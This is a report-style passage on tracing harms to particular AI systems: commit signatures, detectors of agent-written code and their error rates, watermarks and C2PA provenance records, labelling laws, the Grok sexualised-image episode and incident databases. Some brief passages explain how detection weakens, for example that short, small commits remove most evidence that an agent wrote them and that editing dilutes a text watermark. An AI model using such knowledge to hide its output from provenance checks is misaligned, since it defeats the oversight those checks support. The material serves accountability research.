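Users have more immediate reasons to remove the signature. One told Microsoft that the Copilot line could make it look as if they were using an AI their company hadn't approved. VelvetShark mentions people who want to be the sole author of a personal project or whose workplace has rules about contributions. These developers may never have heard of the radar. If managers began to treat an AI signature as a warning sign, many more users would probably turn it off.

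The radar's defenders can reply that, if the tracing is right, each signed case shows that an AI tool helped put a real vulnerability into published software, however many unsigned cases exist. Developers can look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code, and the vendor can test whether its current model still makes it. The model's name in Claude's co-author line and the link to a Copilot session both help with this.

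This is a good defense of collecting cases, but not of ranking tools by the total. If rankings lead people to stop signing, researchers will also lose the individual cases that developers could have learned from.

### Could signing be required?

Requiring every tool to sign its work would remove most of the penalty for openness, because a vendor could no longer lower its count by staying silent. *Agent or Human?* recommends that the makers of coding agents record attribution when the commit is made, since nobody can restore a removed signature afterwards. Segal and colleagues want projects to preserve signatures when squashing commits. They also propose a structured field in security advisories that would distinguish AI that generated a fix from AI that reviewed, tested or documented it, and would name the person who accepted the change.

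Some organisations already encourage disclosure. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* advises contributors to document AI assistance. It accepts co-author lines and mentions a proposed `ai-assisted-by` line, which would avoid implying that the AI is legally an author.

A requirement would be easiest to enforce where one organisation controls the commit, as GitHub does for Copilot's cloud agent. A company can also impose Claude Code's signature setting on all its staff. Enforcement would be much harder on volunteers' own computers, where they can edit the message before anybody else sees it. If only conscientious developers complied, the requirement could make comparisons worse, because even more of the visible flaws would be traced to the tools they prefer.

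Attribution would also need a threshold for how much AI contribution counts. Under Visual Studio Code's `all` setting, a commit gets the same attribution line whether Copilot completed one variable name or wrote the entire change. If nearly every developer accepts an occasional suggestion, nearly every commit will carry the line, and it won't help anyone find code that an AI mostly wrote. The `chatAndAgent` setting avoids this but leaves out inline suggestions, including any that introduce a vulnerability.

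Because Git doesn't verify signatures, a developer could also add Claude's name to a careless change to deflect blame. Segal and colleagues therefore treat every signature as a declaration rather than verified authorship. The false matches with Copilot and Devin were accidents, but if signatures affected sales or legal liability, people would have a reason to fake them.

A link to a session log should be harder to fake than a line of text, because the log has to exist on GitHub's servers and match the change. But the log may contain a developer's private instructions to the agent. Segal and colleagues want structured records that researchers and regulators could use without seeing private prompts, though such records would have to be verified another way.

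## Can AI-written code be recognised when nothing is signed?

Counting the flaws that AI tools introduced without leaving a signature would require recognising the tools' work from its content. *Agent or Human?*, published in October 2026, tested this on millions of real commits. Its detectors ranked commits fairly well by how likely they were to be an AI agent's work, but when they flagged a commit as an agent's, they were usually wrong.

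### What gives an agent away

The researchers collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. Some carried the signature of one of five coding agents: Claude Code, Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. They filtered out ordinary bots and treated the remaining unsigned commits as human. They then deleted the signatures, replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder, and trained detectors to tell the two groups apart. The main test used 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, each from a repository that the detector had not seen in training.

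The detectors were scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best score was 0.859, from a detector that learns which words and symbols are typical of agents. Another, using 32 measurements such as the length of the commit message, got 0.792. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a strong language model, got 0.802 after seeing 16 labeled examples, about the same as the other two.

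Most of the evidence is in the commit message. The word-based detector scored 0.859 from the message alone but only 0.716 from the code alone. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages have a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. A detector using only three numbers (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) scored 0.789, almost as high as one using all 32 measurements.

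The researchers then compared each agent commit only with human commits of similar size from the same repository, month and programming language. For Claude Code, the measurement-based detector's score fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and the word-based detector's score fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot was easier to recognise, with scores of 0.692 and 0.737 respectively. A developer who told Claude Code to make small commits with short messages would therefore remove most of the evidence without changing the style of the code.

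Code itself gives little sign of whether an AI wrote it. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for comments in which developers said that an AI wrote a function or file. It compared this code with older code of similar length from the same projects and found only small differences on more than 50 measures. Earlier laboratory studies had found larger differences. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers use AI in a careful and controlled way on real projects. Their sample includes only developers who disclosed their AI use, so AI-written code from less careful developers may be easier to recognise.

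Detectors also have trouble with agents that weren't in their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, the word-based detector scored 0.524 on its commits. The measurement-based one scored 0.702, but at the cutoff that worked best for the other agents, it identified only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Cursor, Devin and Jules were much easier to recognise when left out, with scores of at least 0.893, although those tests had far fewer commits.

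Even a familiar agent can become harder to recognise. A detector trained on data from June 2025, and not changed afterwards, scored 0.83 on Copilot's commits in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's messages contained the stock line "Initial plan", which suggests that the detector had partly learned to recognise a template. A chart of detected Copilot commits could therefore have shown a drop in use when only the wording of the messages had changed.

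### Why most flags are wrong

In the main test, 5.9% of the commits came from agents. The word-based detector found about half of them (a recall of 0.497), but only a third of its flags were correct (a precision of 0.332). Per 1,000 commits, that works out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Human commits | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

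The detector wrongly flags about 6.3% of human commits (59 of 941). Because there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, these false flags outnumber the correct ones two to one.

The problem is worse for a rarely used tool such as Cursor, which made fewer than one in 1,000 of the commits. The measurement-based detector caught 65% of Cursor's commits, but for each one it caught, it also flagged several hundred human commits.

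A detector's precision can also rise without any change to the detector. The measurement-based detector's training and cutoff were fixed in June 2025, but its precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32% over the following months. Claude Code's share of the commits had grown from 0.3% to 10.8%, so more of the flags were correct, even though the detector's ranking had not improved. It caught at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any of those months.

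Some of the "false" flags may be correct, because the human group probably includes AI-written commits whose developers removed the signature. Suppose an agent wrote 30 of the 941 human commits in the table, and the detector flagged half of those 30. Then 44 of the 88 flags would be right, which is an improvement, but still only half. The actual number of such commits is unknown.

### Estimating a total from unreliable flags

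A detector that is often wrong about single commits can still help to estimate a total, provided its error rates are known. The flagged share of a collection is made up of the agent commits that the detector catches and the human commits that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false positive rate is the share of human commits that the detector flags. Solving for the true share gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction, and use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

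true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

If the word-based detector flagged 12% of the commits in a new set of projects, the error rates from the main test would put the true share of agent commits at (12 − 6.3) ÷ (49.7 − 6.3), or about 13%. The two percentages are close because the detector misses about as many agent commits as it wrongly flags other commits. The formula can't be used to identify which flags are wrong.

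The estimate depends on the detector's error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 9% of human commits in the new projects instead of 6.3%, the estimate would fall from 13% to about 7%. At 4%, it would rise to nearly 18%. The tests on Copilot and Claude Code suggest that error rates can differ this much between projects and months. To measure them, an investigator would therefore need a sample of commits from the same projects and period, with authorship known by other means.

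### A classifier on the top 1,000 repositories

*AI Code in the Wild* (December 2025) had no such sample. It ran a classifier on code from GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories, covering 2022 to mid-2025, and on more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. The classifier combines five detectors designed for ordinary text.

To validate the classifier, the researchers assembled about 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010, before AI coding tools existed, and an equal number written by 11 language models for 165 set tasks. On the 70% of files held back for testing, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.718, a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722. Since the two groups were the same size, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human-written files.

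People certainly wrote the old files, but those files don't represent well what people write today. The AI files also included a larger share of web and application code (56%, compared with 26% of the human files), so part of the classifier's success could have come from recognising web code.

A classifier with these error rates would flag 29% of files as AI-written even if people had written them all. In the 1,000 repositories, it flagged 25% of Java files, 27% of C files and 45% of TypeScript files. Adjusting for the error rates with the Rogan-Gladen correction gives −7%, −3% and 39%. A negative share is impossible, so the error rates from the validation can't be right for modern Java and C, and there is no good reason to trust them for TypeScript.

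The study also puts AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, and GitHub Copilot was in a limited preview until June. False positives are a much more likely explanation than such early and widespread use.

The findings about vulnerabilities have the same weakness. The classifier attributed less than a quarter of the flaws to AI, a smaller share than it would be expected to flag by mistake. The study also reports that AI introduces a larger share of flaws than it fixes in every language examined, yet its timeline shows AI fixing more than it introduces for most of the period. It reports that attackers could exploit 86.8% of the AI-flagged flaws over a network, against 80.8% of the others, but a classifier that tends to mistake web code for AI code would produce such a gap by itself.

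The study can still suggest which flaws to investigate. The classifier flagged half of the code behind one type of output-encoding flaw, well above its 29% error rate, so researchers could check whether that flaw is also common in signed AI commits. But the study can't show how many AI-written vulnerabilities the Vibe Security Radar misses. Its researchers acknowledge that they did no extensive error analysis of the classifier, and they leave how its errors affect their conclusions to future work.

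### Which model wrote it?

Attributing an incident to a particular system requires identifying which model wrote the code, which is harder than telling AI code from human code. Detectors appear to do this well in laboratory tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, had ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen solve the same 2,869 programming puzzles. Their detector identified the source with an average F1 of 92.9% when the code had no comments and 98.4% when it did. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, distinguished 20 models with 88.5% accuracy on server programs written for 250 set tasks, and five models in OpenAI's GPT family with 95.8% accuracy. For C programs, *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 95.4%.

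AI models do seem to leave recognisable patterns in the code they write. When Tihanyi and colleagues automatically shortened the names of variables and functions, their detector still picked the right model from 20 candidates 84% of the time, so it can't have relied mainly on naming habits. They also tested it on 500 programs for entirely new tasks, and its accuracy on the GPT models dropped by only one or two percentage points.

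But the conditions were much easier than in a real investigation. In the tests by Guo and colleagues and by Tihanyi's team, every program came from a model whose code the detector had been trained on, and none came from a person. Such a detector would attribute even a human programmer's code to a model. All the models also wrote code for the same tasks, and nobody edited it afterwards. Detectors can also be less accurate on a programming language they weren't trained on. When Guo's team trained their detector on C, Go and Java and tested it on Python without comments, its accuracy was 69.7%.

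Results are much worse with more varied code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on human-written code and code from 77 models in 11 families. The detectors had to identify only the family. The best one scored 32.8% on macro F1, which averages the F1 for each possible source so that rare sources count as much as common ones.

This detector recognised 99.6% of the human code and 80.7% of OpenAI's, but only 7.0% of DeepSeek's. It attributed 13.1% of DeepSeek's code to OpenAI. A list of flaws based on these labels would therefore put a DeepSeek flaw under OpenAI's name almost twice as often as under DeepSeek's. The detector also often labelled code from Google's Gemini as coming from Gemma, another Google family. Claude wasn't among the 11 families, so a detector trained on this collection would have to give Claude's code another label.

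Detectors perform even worse on new models. The detectors that Orel and colleagues trained had an average macro F1 of 0.149 for models included in the training data and 0.046 for other models from the same families. Companies release new models every few months, so an investigator would often be dealing with a model that was not in the detector's training data.

A detector can have high accuracy despite such failures. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a detector that was 88.4% accurate on a collection of code from humans and ten families of models. But humans wrote 88.4% of that code, so labelling everything human would be just as accurate. The detector's macro F1 was only 0.086. Giving the rare sources more weight in training raised it to 0.345. The best detector in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), another entry in the same competition, reached 0.396.

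### Naming the tool instead

Naming the coding agent behind a pull request is easier, because agents describe their work in different ways. Copilot, for example, starts 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) classified 33,580 pull requests by which of five agents had written them, with an F1 of 97.2%, but its method found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

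That study concluded that OpenAI's Codex stands out for its long, multi-line commit messages. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), found instead that Codex's messages are unusually short, with a median of 35 characters. The earlier analysis had shown that message format helps to distinguish Codex, but not whether its messages are unusually long or short. Signatures had also made the results harder to interpret, because adding one turns a single-line message into a multi-line one, so a detector that appears to recognise writing style may be detecting the signature.

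Ghaleb therefore removed signatures, links and tool names before measuring anything. When the detector used only the remaining text, its F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.983 for Codex and from 0.717 to 0.446 for Claude Code. The data had only 458 Claude Code pull requests, which partly explains the low scores, but the drop shows how much the detector depended on the signature to identify Claude Code. Code alone was again weak evidence, with an F1 of 0.589 across the five agents.

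Even a correct answer may not be enough for a count by model, because recognising the tool doesn't reveal which model it was running.

### Reviewing, estimating and blaming

The most practical use of these detectors is to rank commits by how likely they are to be an agent's. In *Agent or Human?*, 31.6% of the 1% of commits that the measurement-based detector scored highest were an agent's, compared with 5.9% of all commits. A security team that checked only that 1% for unsigned AI code would find about five times as much as by picking the same number of commits at random, but would still miss about 95% of the agent commits. A wrong flag wastes a few minutes of the team's time, and nobody gets blamed for it. Ghaleb similarly considers flags for unknown agents suitable for "triage rather than adjudication".

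Detectors could also improve on Zhao's rough estimate of how many AI-written vulnerabilities the radar misses. Researchers would run a detector on the commits that introduced known flaws, count the ones it flags as AI-written, and correct that count for the detector's errors. They would need error rates measured on flawed commits, because these may not look like typical commits.

Totals for each tool would be harder to estimate, because detectors recognise some tools' code more often than others'. The measurement-based detector flagged 46% of Claude Code's commits, 55% of Copilot's and 65% of Cursor's. Signatures make Claude Code's work more visible than its rivals', so a ranking based on this detector's flags instead could go from overstating Claude Code's share to understating it.

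None of these methods is accurate enough to attribute a particular flaw to a particular tool. Suppose the word-based detector flags the unsigned commit that introduced a vulnerability, and nothing else is known about the commit. If it is like those in the main test, the chance that an agent wrote it is about one in three. Even a perfect method of identifying the agent would then be right only about a third of the time, and real methods are far from perfect. The investigator would need other evidence, such as a session log or the developer's account. A watermark could also help, but only if the provider had embedded one when the model generated the code.

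## Can watermarks and provenance records name the system behind an image, video or text?

Watermarks and signed provenance records can often name the company whose AI made a file, and sometimes the product. They rarely identify the user or the exact version of the model. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, which a matching detector can find. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file, naming the tool and describing what it did. Both work only if the provider marked the content and the mark is still there when somebody checks.

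### How a text watermark works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. A widely studied scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) slightly changes these scores:

1. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". The list looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.
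2. The software raises the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.
3. To check a text later, a detector reconstructs the green lists and counts how many tokens were on theirs.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test statistic, which I restate here in simpler symbols:

z = (G − γm) ÷ √(mγ(1 − γ))

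Here m is the number of tokens in the text, γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, and G is how many of them are green. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and each green list covers half the vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the key would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would flag the text. By the formula, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

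Short or edited texts are much harder to identify. A 40-token text with the same proportion of green tokens (26) has a z of only 1.9, which about one in 35 unmarked texts would reach. If a person rewrote half of the 200-token text, the expected number of green tokens would fall to 115 or lower, and z to about 2.1.

The real false positive rate can be higher than the formula implies. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found this for 200-token texts with half the vocabulary green, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also describes the z-score as imprecise. One reason is that the formula treats tokens as independent. If a text repeats a phrase, the detector may count the same coincidence several times. A provider therefore needs to test its detector on plenty of human writing before anyone relies on odds like one in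 90,000.

The watermark also depends on the model having a choice of words, and *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the test detects more when many tokens are plausible. In code, often only one token makes sense, such as a closing bracket, so a watermark would probably be less help with unsigned commits than with essays. Raising the scores of green tokens further makes the watermark stronger but the text worse, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains.

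Google DeepMind's SynthID is among the best-known watermarks in commercial use. Its text version uses a knockout tournament rather than a green list. The model samples several candidate tokens, and scores that depend on a secret key determine which one wins. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high scores. Other versions hide a signal in images, audio and video.

A match shows that the content probably came from a system using a particular key, which usually identifies the provider. If the provider uses one key for all its models, the match can't show which model wrote the text. A separate key for each model would solve this, but each extra key an investigator tries adds another chance of a false match. With a threshold of 4, the formula gives a false match about once in 32,000 unmarked texts for one key and about once in 1,600 for 20 keys.

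### What a signed record contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for signed provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. When an AI image generator follows the standard, it does the following:

1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, such as that an AI system created the image.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the image data change, and adds it to the assertions.
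3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate identifies the key's owner.
4. It puts the assertions, claim and signature together in a "manifest" and embeds this in the image file.

Anyone can then verify the signature and recalculate the hash. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the software signs on behalf of the certificate's owner. The owner is normally the company that makes the software, according to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), which specifies a separate statement for people who want to prove their own role. An ordinary record therefore identifies the vendor but not the user, and it includes the model's version only if the vendor added it.

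A valid signature can show that nobody has changed the statements in a provenance record since signing, but it can't reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. The signed statements may also be false. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard protects only part of the file. Data in an "exclusion range" can change without the check failing.

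A genuine record can also lead an investigator to the wrong company. Suppose somebody makes a fake photograph with an unmarked tool and then sharpens it with a commercial AI editor that adds Content Credentials. The record correctly names the editor but not the tool that made the fake.

### What happens when someone shares the file

Platforms usually compress uploaded images and videos. If the platform discards the attached data, the manifest is lost. If it keeps the manifest, the hash in it no longer matches the compressed file. A checker can then tell that the file has changed, but not whether the cause was compression or tampering. The platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest that includes the old one and lists the compression as an edit.

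*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip Content Credentials. A watermark in the image itself is more likely to survive. It can also carry an identifier that leads to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere, a method that TechInformed describes as part of C2PA's "durable" credentials.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) acknowledges that no single technique is good enough yet for most content shared online. It asks companies that sign the Code to attach signed data to images, audio and video and to watermark them as well. For ordinary text, which can't carry attached data, a watermark is enough. The Code also notes that there are no recognised benchmarks yet, and lets companies rely on their own documented tests in the meantime. Until independent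 testers use a common benchmark, companies' figures for how often their marks survive will be hard to compare.

### What a missing mark shows

A missing mark is usually weak evidence that a particular system didn't produce the content. Suppose an investigator thinks an image is equally likely to have come from generator A, which marks everything, or from a tool that marks nothing. If 80% of A's images lose their marks when people share them, a missing mark lowers the chance that A made this one from 50% to only 44%. If just 10% lose them, the chance falls to 9%. A missing mark is useful only if the investigator knows that the mark would probably have survived.

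As with commit signatures, marks make some providers much easier to blame than others. Here are three imaginary generators that each produce 1,000 harmful images:

| Generator | Marks that survive | Images traced | Images of unknown origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: watermark and signed record | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| B: signed record only | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| C: no mark | None | 0 | 1,000 |

A accounts for 89% of the traced images but only a third of the harm. A and B also produced 1,550 of the 2,550 images of unknown origin, so an unknown origin doesn't mean that an image came from an unmarked tool.

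Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will often be in C's position. If the software around the model adds the watermark, users can run the model without that software. The Commission's Code encourages developers to build watermarking into the model itself but doesn't require it. During drafting, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models.

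### Who can check for a mark

Anyone can check a C2PA signature using only public information, but checking a watermark usually requires a secret key. Providers have good reason not to publish the key, since anyone who had it could forge the watermark, so outsiders depend on a detector that the provider runs. Google, for example, has let people check images for SynthID in its Gemini app since November 2025, but that check can only find Google's own watermark.

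Companies that sign the Commission's Code must offer a free detector, although smaller ones may charge for heavy use. The detector must be open to the public if the public might see the content. But companies may restrict detection of watermarks in ordinary text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because unreliable results could mislead people. Users can request a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash of the content, which would be useful as evidence in a dispute.

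Each company has to detect only its own system's output, so an investigator with an image of unknown origin may have to try one detector after another. Even if all the results are negative, the image could still have come from an open-weight model or a tool that doesn't mark its output, or its mark could have been lost.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that they are artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

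The article requires a mark showing that AI was used, but not which AI. The voluntary Code encourages companies to record the names of the system and provider, and lets them add the model's version. The provider's name will often be available anyway. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed data, and a C2PA certificate identifies the signer. A match from a company's own detector also points to that company.

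China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put their name or a code for it in the file's metadata, along with a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so the provider's name can be lost if the metadata is removed.

California requires the most detail. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. The act took effect in August 2026, and the state amended it on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment kept these details but extended the duty to providers with fewer than a million monthly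 users. The amendment also exempted minor changes such as cropping and resizing, which should reduce the number of files that name a tool used only for trivial edits.

| Law | Content | Must the mark name the provider? | Must it name the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Audio, images, video, text | No | No |
| China, labelling measures | Text, images, audio, video | Yes, by name or code | No |
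| California, AI Transparency Act | Images, video, audio | Yes | Yes, with its version |

California's rule doesn't cover text, so it won't help trace a false police report or a piece of code. Disclosures in other media should survive more often from 1 January 2027, when large platforms must start showing users this kind of data instead of removing it (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025).

### Grok's images on X

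Investigators sometimes don't need a mark because the system publishes its output under its own name. On 29 December 2025, the social network X offered users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to make others appear undressed or in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further limits on 14 January, according to Newswav.

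The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaling this up to about 4.62 million images gives the published total of 3,002,712.

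With such a large sample, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less certain because the sample had only 101 such images, so chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter more for this estimate. If the method wrongly put one in 1,000 of the other images in this group, those errors would account for about 20 of the 101.

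The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. This total is compatible with CCDH's, since CCDH also counted men and children and covered 11 days. CCDH also used a broad definition that included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

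Unusually, outsiders could count both the sexualised images and all the images Grok had posted, so they could calculate a rate, 65%, as well as a total. No matching figure exists for generators that deliver images privately, so the rate can't show whether Grok was worse than they were. The total also leaves out any images that Grok made but didn't post on X.

CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of those people had no objection. Musk, for example, reposted pictures of himself in a bikini. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes all of the roughly 3 million images as "non-consensual". Many surely were,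 but CCDH's sample can't show how many.

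## How do public incident databases decide which system to name?

Public incident databases mostly name the system named in a news report or court document, and they leave the name out when their sources don't give one. Three databases cover AI incidents of all kinds. Volunteers submit stories to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs. Curators choose the entries in the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. The OECD's monitor relies on software that scans the news.

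### From a news story to an entry

An AIID entry starts when someone submits a source, usually a news article, through a web form. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of these, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read.

An editor then decides whether the source describes a new event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls each source a "report" and the database's own summary of the event an "incident ID". Later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event become further reports on the existing entry. For example, the entry on OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 has 45 reports but counts as one incident.

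To qualify, a source must describe a specific event in which AI contributed to harm or near harm. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage, such as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. Under the editors' "but-for" test, AI contributed if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it, even if AI wasn't the main cause.

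In the West Midlands Police case, an entry about the false report would pass easily, because the report probably wouldn't have included the invented match without Copilot. An entry about the ban on away fans might not pass, because the ban might well have happened anyway.

Passing the test also doesn't show that one product is more dangerous than another. The test compares the event with what would have happened without AI, not with what would have happened with a rival product. A scam that depends on a fake video passes even if any of ten generators could have made it.

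A report of a danger that hasn't yet harmed anybody counts as an "issue" rather than an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category because such reports had piled up in the review queue. One described how small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

They also introduced the "variant", a new event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. They expected generative AI to produce incidents far faster than before, and variants let editors group repeated failures under one entry.

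This can lower the incident count for a system whose identity is known. If a named chatbot makes the same harmful mistake 20 times, editors may record one incident and 19 variants. If nobody knows which chatbots were involved, the guide advises against treating the events as variants, so they are more likely to get separate entries.

### One entry, field by field

Each AIID entry has four fields for the people, organisations and systems involved. The "alleged developer" built, trained or supplied the AI, and the "alleged deployer" chose, operated or used it in the event. The other two fields list the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the "implicated systems", which can be products, models or general types of system.

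Atherton and McGregor use a real entry as an example. It concerns an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case, In re Prince Global Holdings, and that contained AI-generated legal errors. Their rules and sample tags would fill in the entry like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | The day the firm filed the motion |
| Alleged deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; law firms |
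| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; courts; parties in this case; parties to legal proceedings |
| Implicated systems | Generative AI systems; AI-assisted legal drafting systems |
| Alleged developer | No company, unless a source identifies the tool |

Most specific tags have a general one beside them, so a search for all incidents involving law firms will find the Sullivan & Cromwell incident. The guide doesn't name an AI product for this incident. It also tells editors not to use a law firm's clients, the style of the output or a product's popularity to infer that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made the tool. Editors may use a general label such as "generative AI developers". A table by deployer would therefore list the incident under Sullivan & Cromwell, while a table by developer might not list it under any company.

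The rule against guessing loses some correct attributions, since "probably ChatGPT" would often be right. But if editors always guessed the most popular product, its count would rise whenever a source didn't name the tool. The ranking already partly reflects popularity, and these guesses would add to that effect.

Under the guide, editors should also remove uninformative tags such as "Unknown" from old entries and use a general label or nothing instead. Doing so will lower the number of "unknown" developers in the database even if nobody identifies any of them. Merging two names for the same company can raise the company's incident count without any new incident.

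### How the OECD's monitor differs

The OECD's monitor starts with articles that a news platform has grouped by event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly have led to harm) or neither. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

Part of this gap comes from duplicates. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count an article that appears a week after the first reports as a second incident. It also picks up general stories about a pattern of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three separate cases remained.

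The AIAAIC Repository is closer to the AIID in method because its entries are also curated. Its name indicates a wider scope, including controversies and forms of automation that might not qualify as AI elsewhere. Some entries give only the month or year of an incident, which makes them harder to match with entries in other databases.

### Which names come out on top

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to sort the reports by type of harm, severity and other features. MIT describes the resulting patterns as indicative. MIT's *Alleged Developers* reports that the developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents. OpenAI has the largest share of the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, at 14%, and Meta has 10%.

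The ten "developers" probably include "unknown", which would take up about half of the total. If all ten were companies, the eight besides OpenAI and Meta would have to average 9.5% each, almost as much as Meta. If "unknown" does take up about half, OpenAI has roughly a quarter of the incidents in this group that have a named developer.

So many developers are unknown partly because so many incidents are scams. MIT finds more incidents of malicious use than of any other kind, and most of these involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The victim of a fake video call can't see which tool made it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found the same problem in a larger collection. In 1,706 of its 3,828 misuse incidents (45%), they could not name any organisation that had provided or deployed the AI.

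The leading names have also changed. Tesla and Facebook came first in older tables by deployer. OpenAI's numbers rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, which run to September 2026, Alphabet has the most incidents and OpenAI comes second.

A "developer" in such a table may be a carmaker, a platform or a model provider. Tesla makes cars and their driver-assistance software. Meta runs social networks whose algorithms determine what billions of people see, and it also makes chatbots. OpenAI supplies models that other companies build into their products. A car crash, a harmful recommendation and a scammer's use of a chatbot each add one to a developer's total, although they arise from very different kinds of use.

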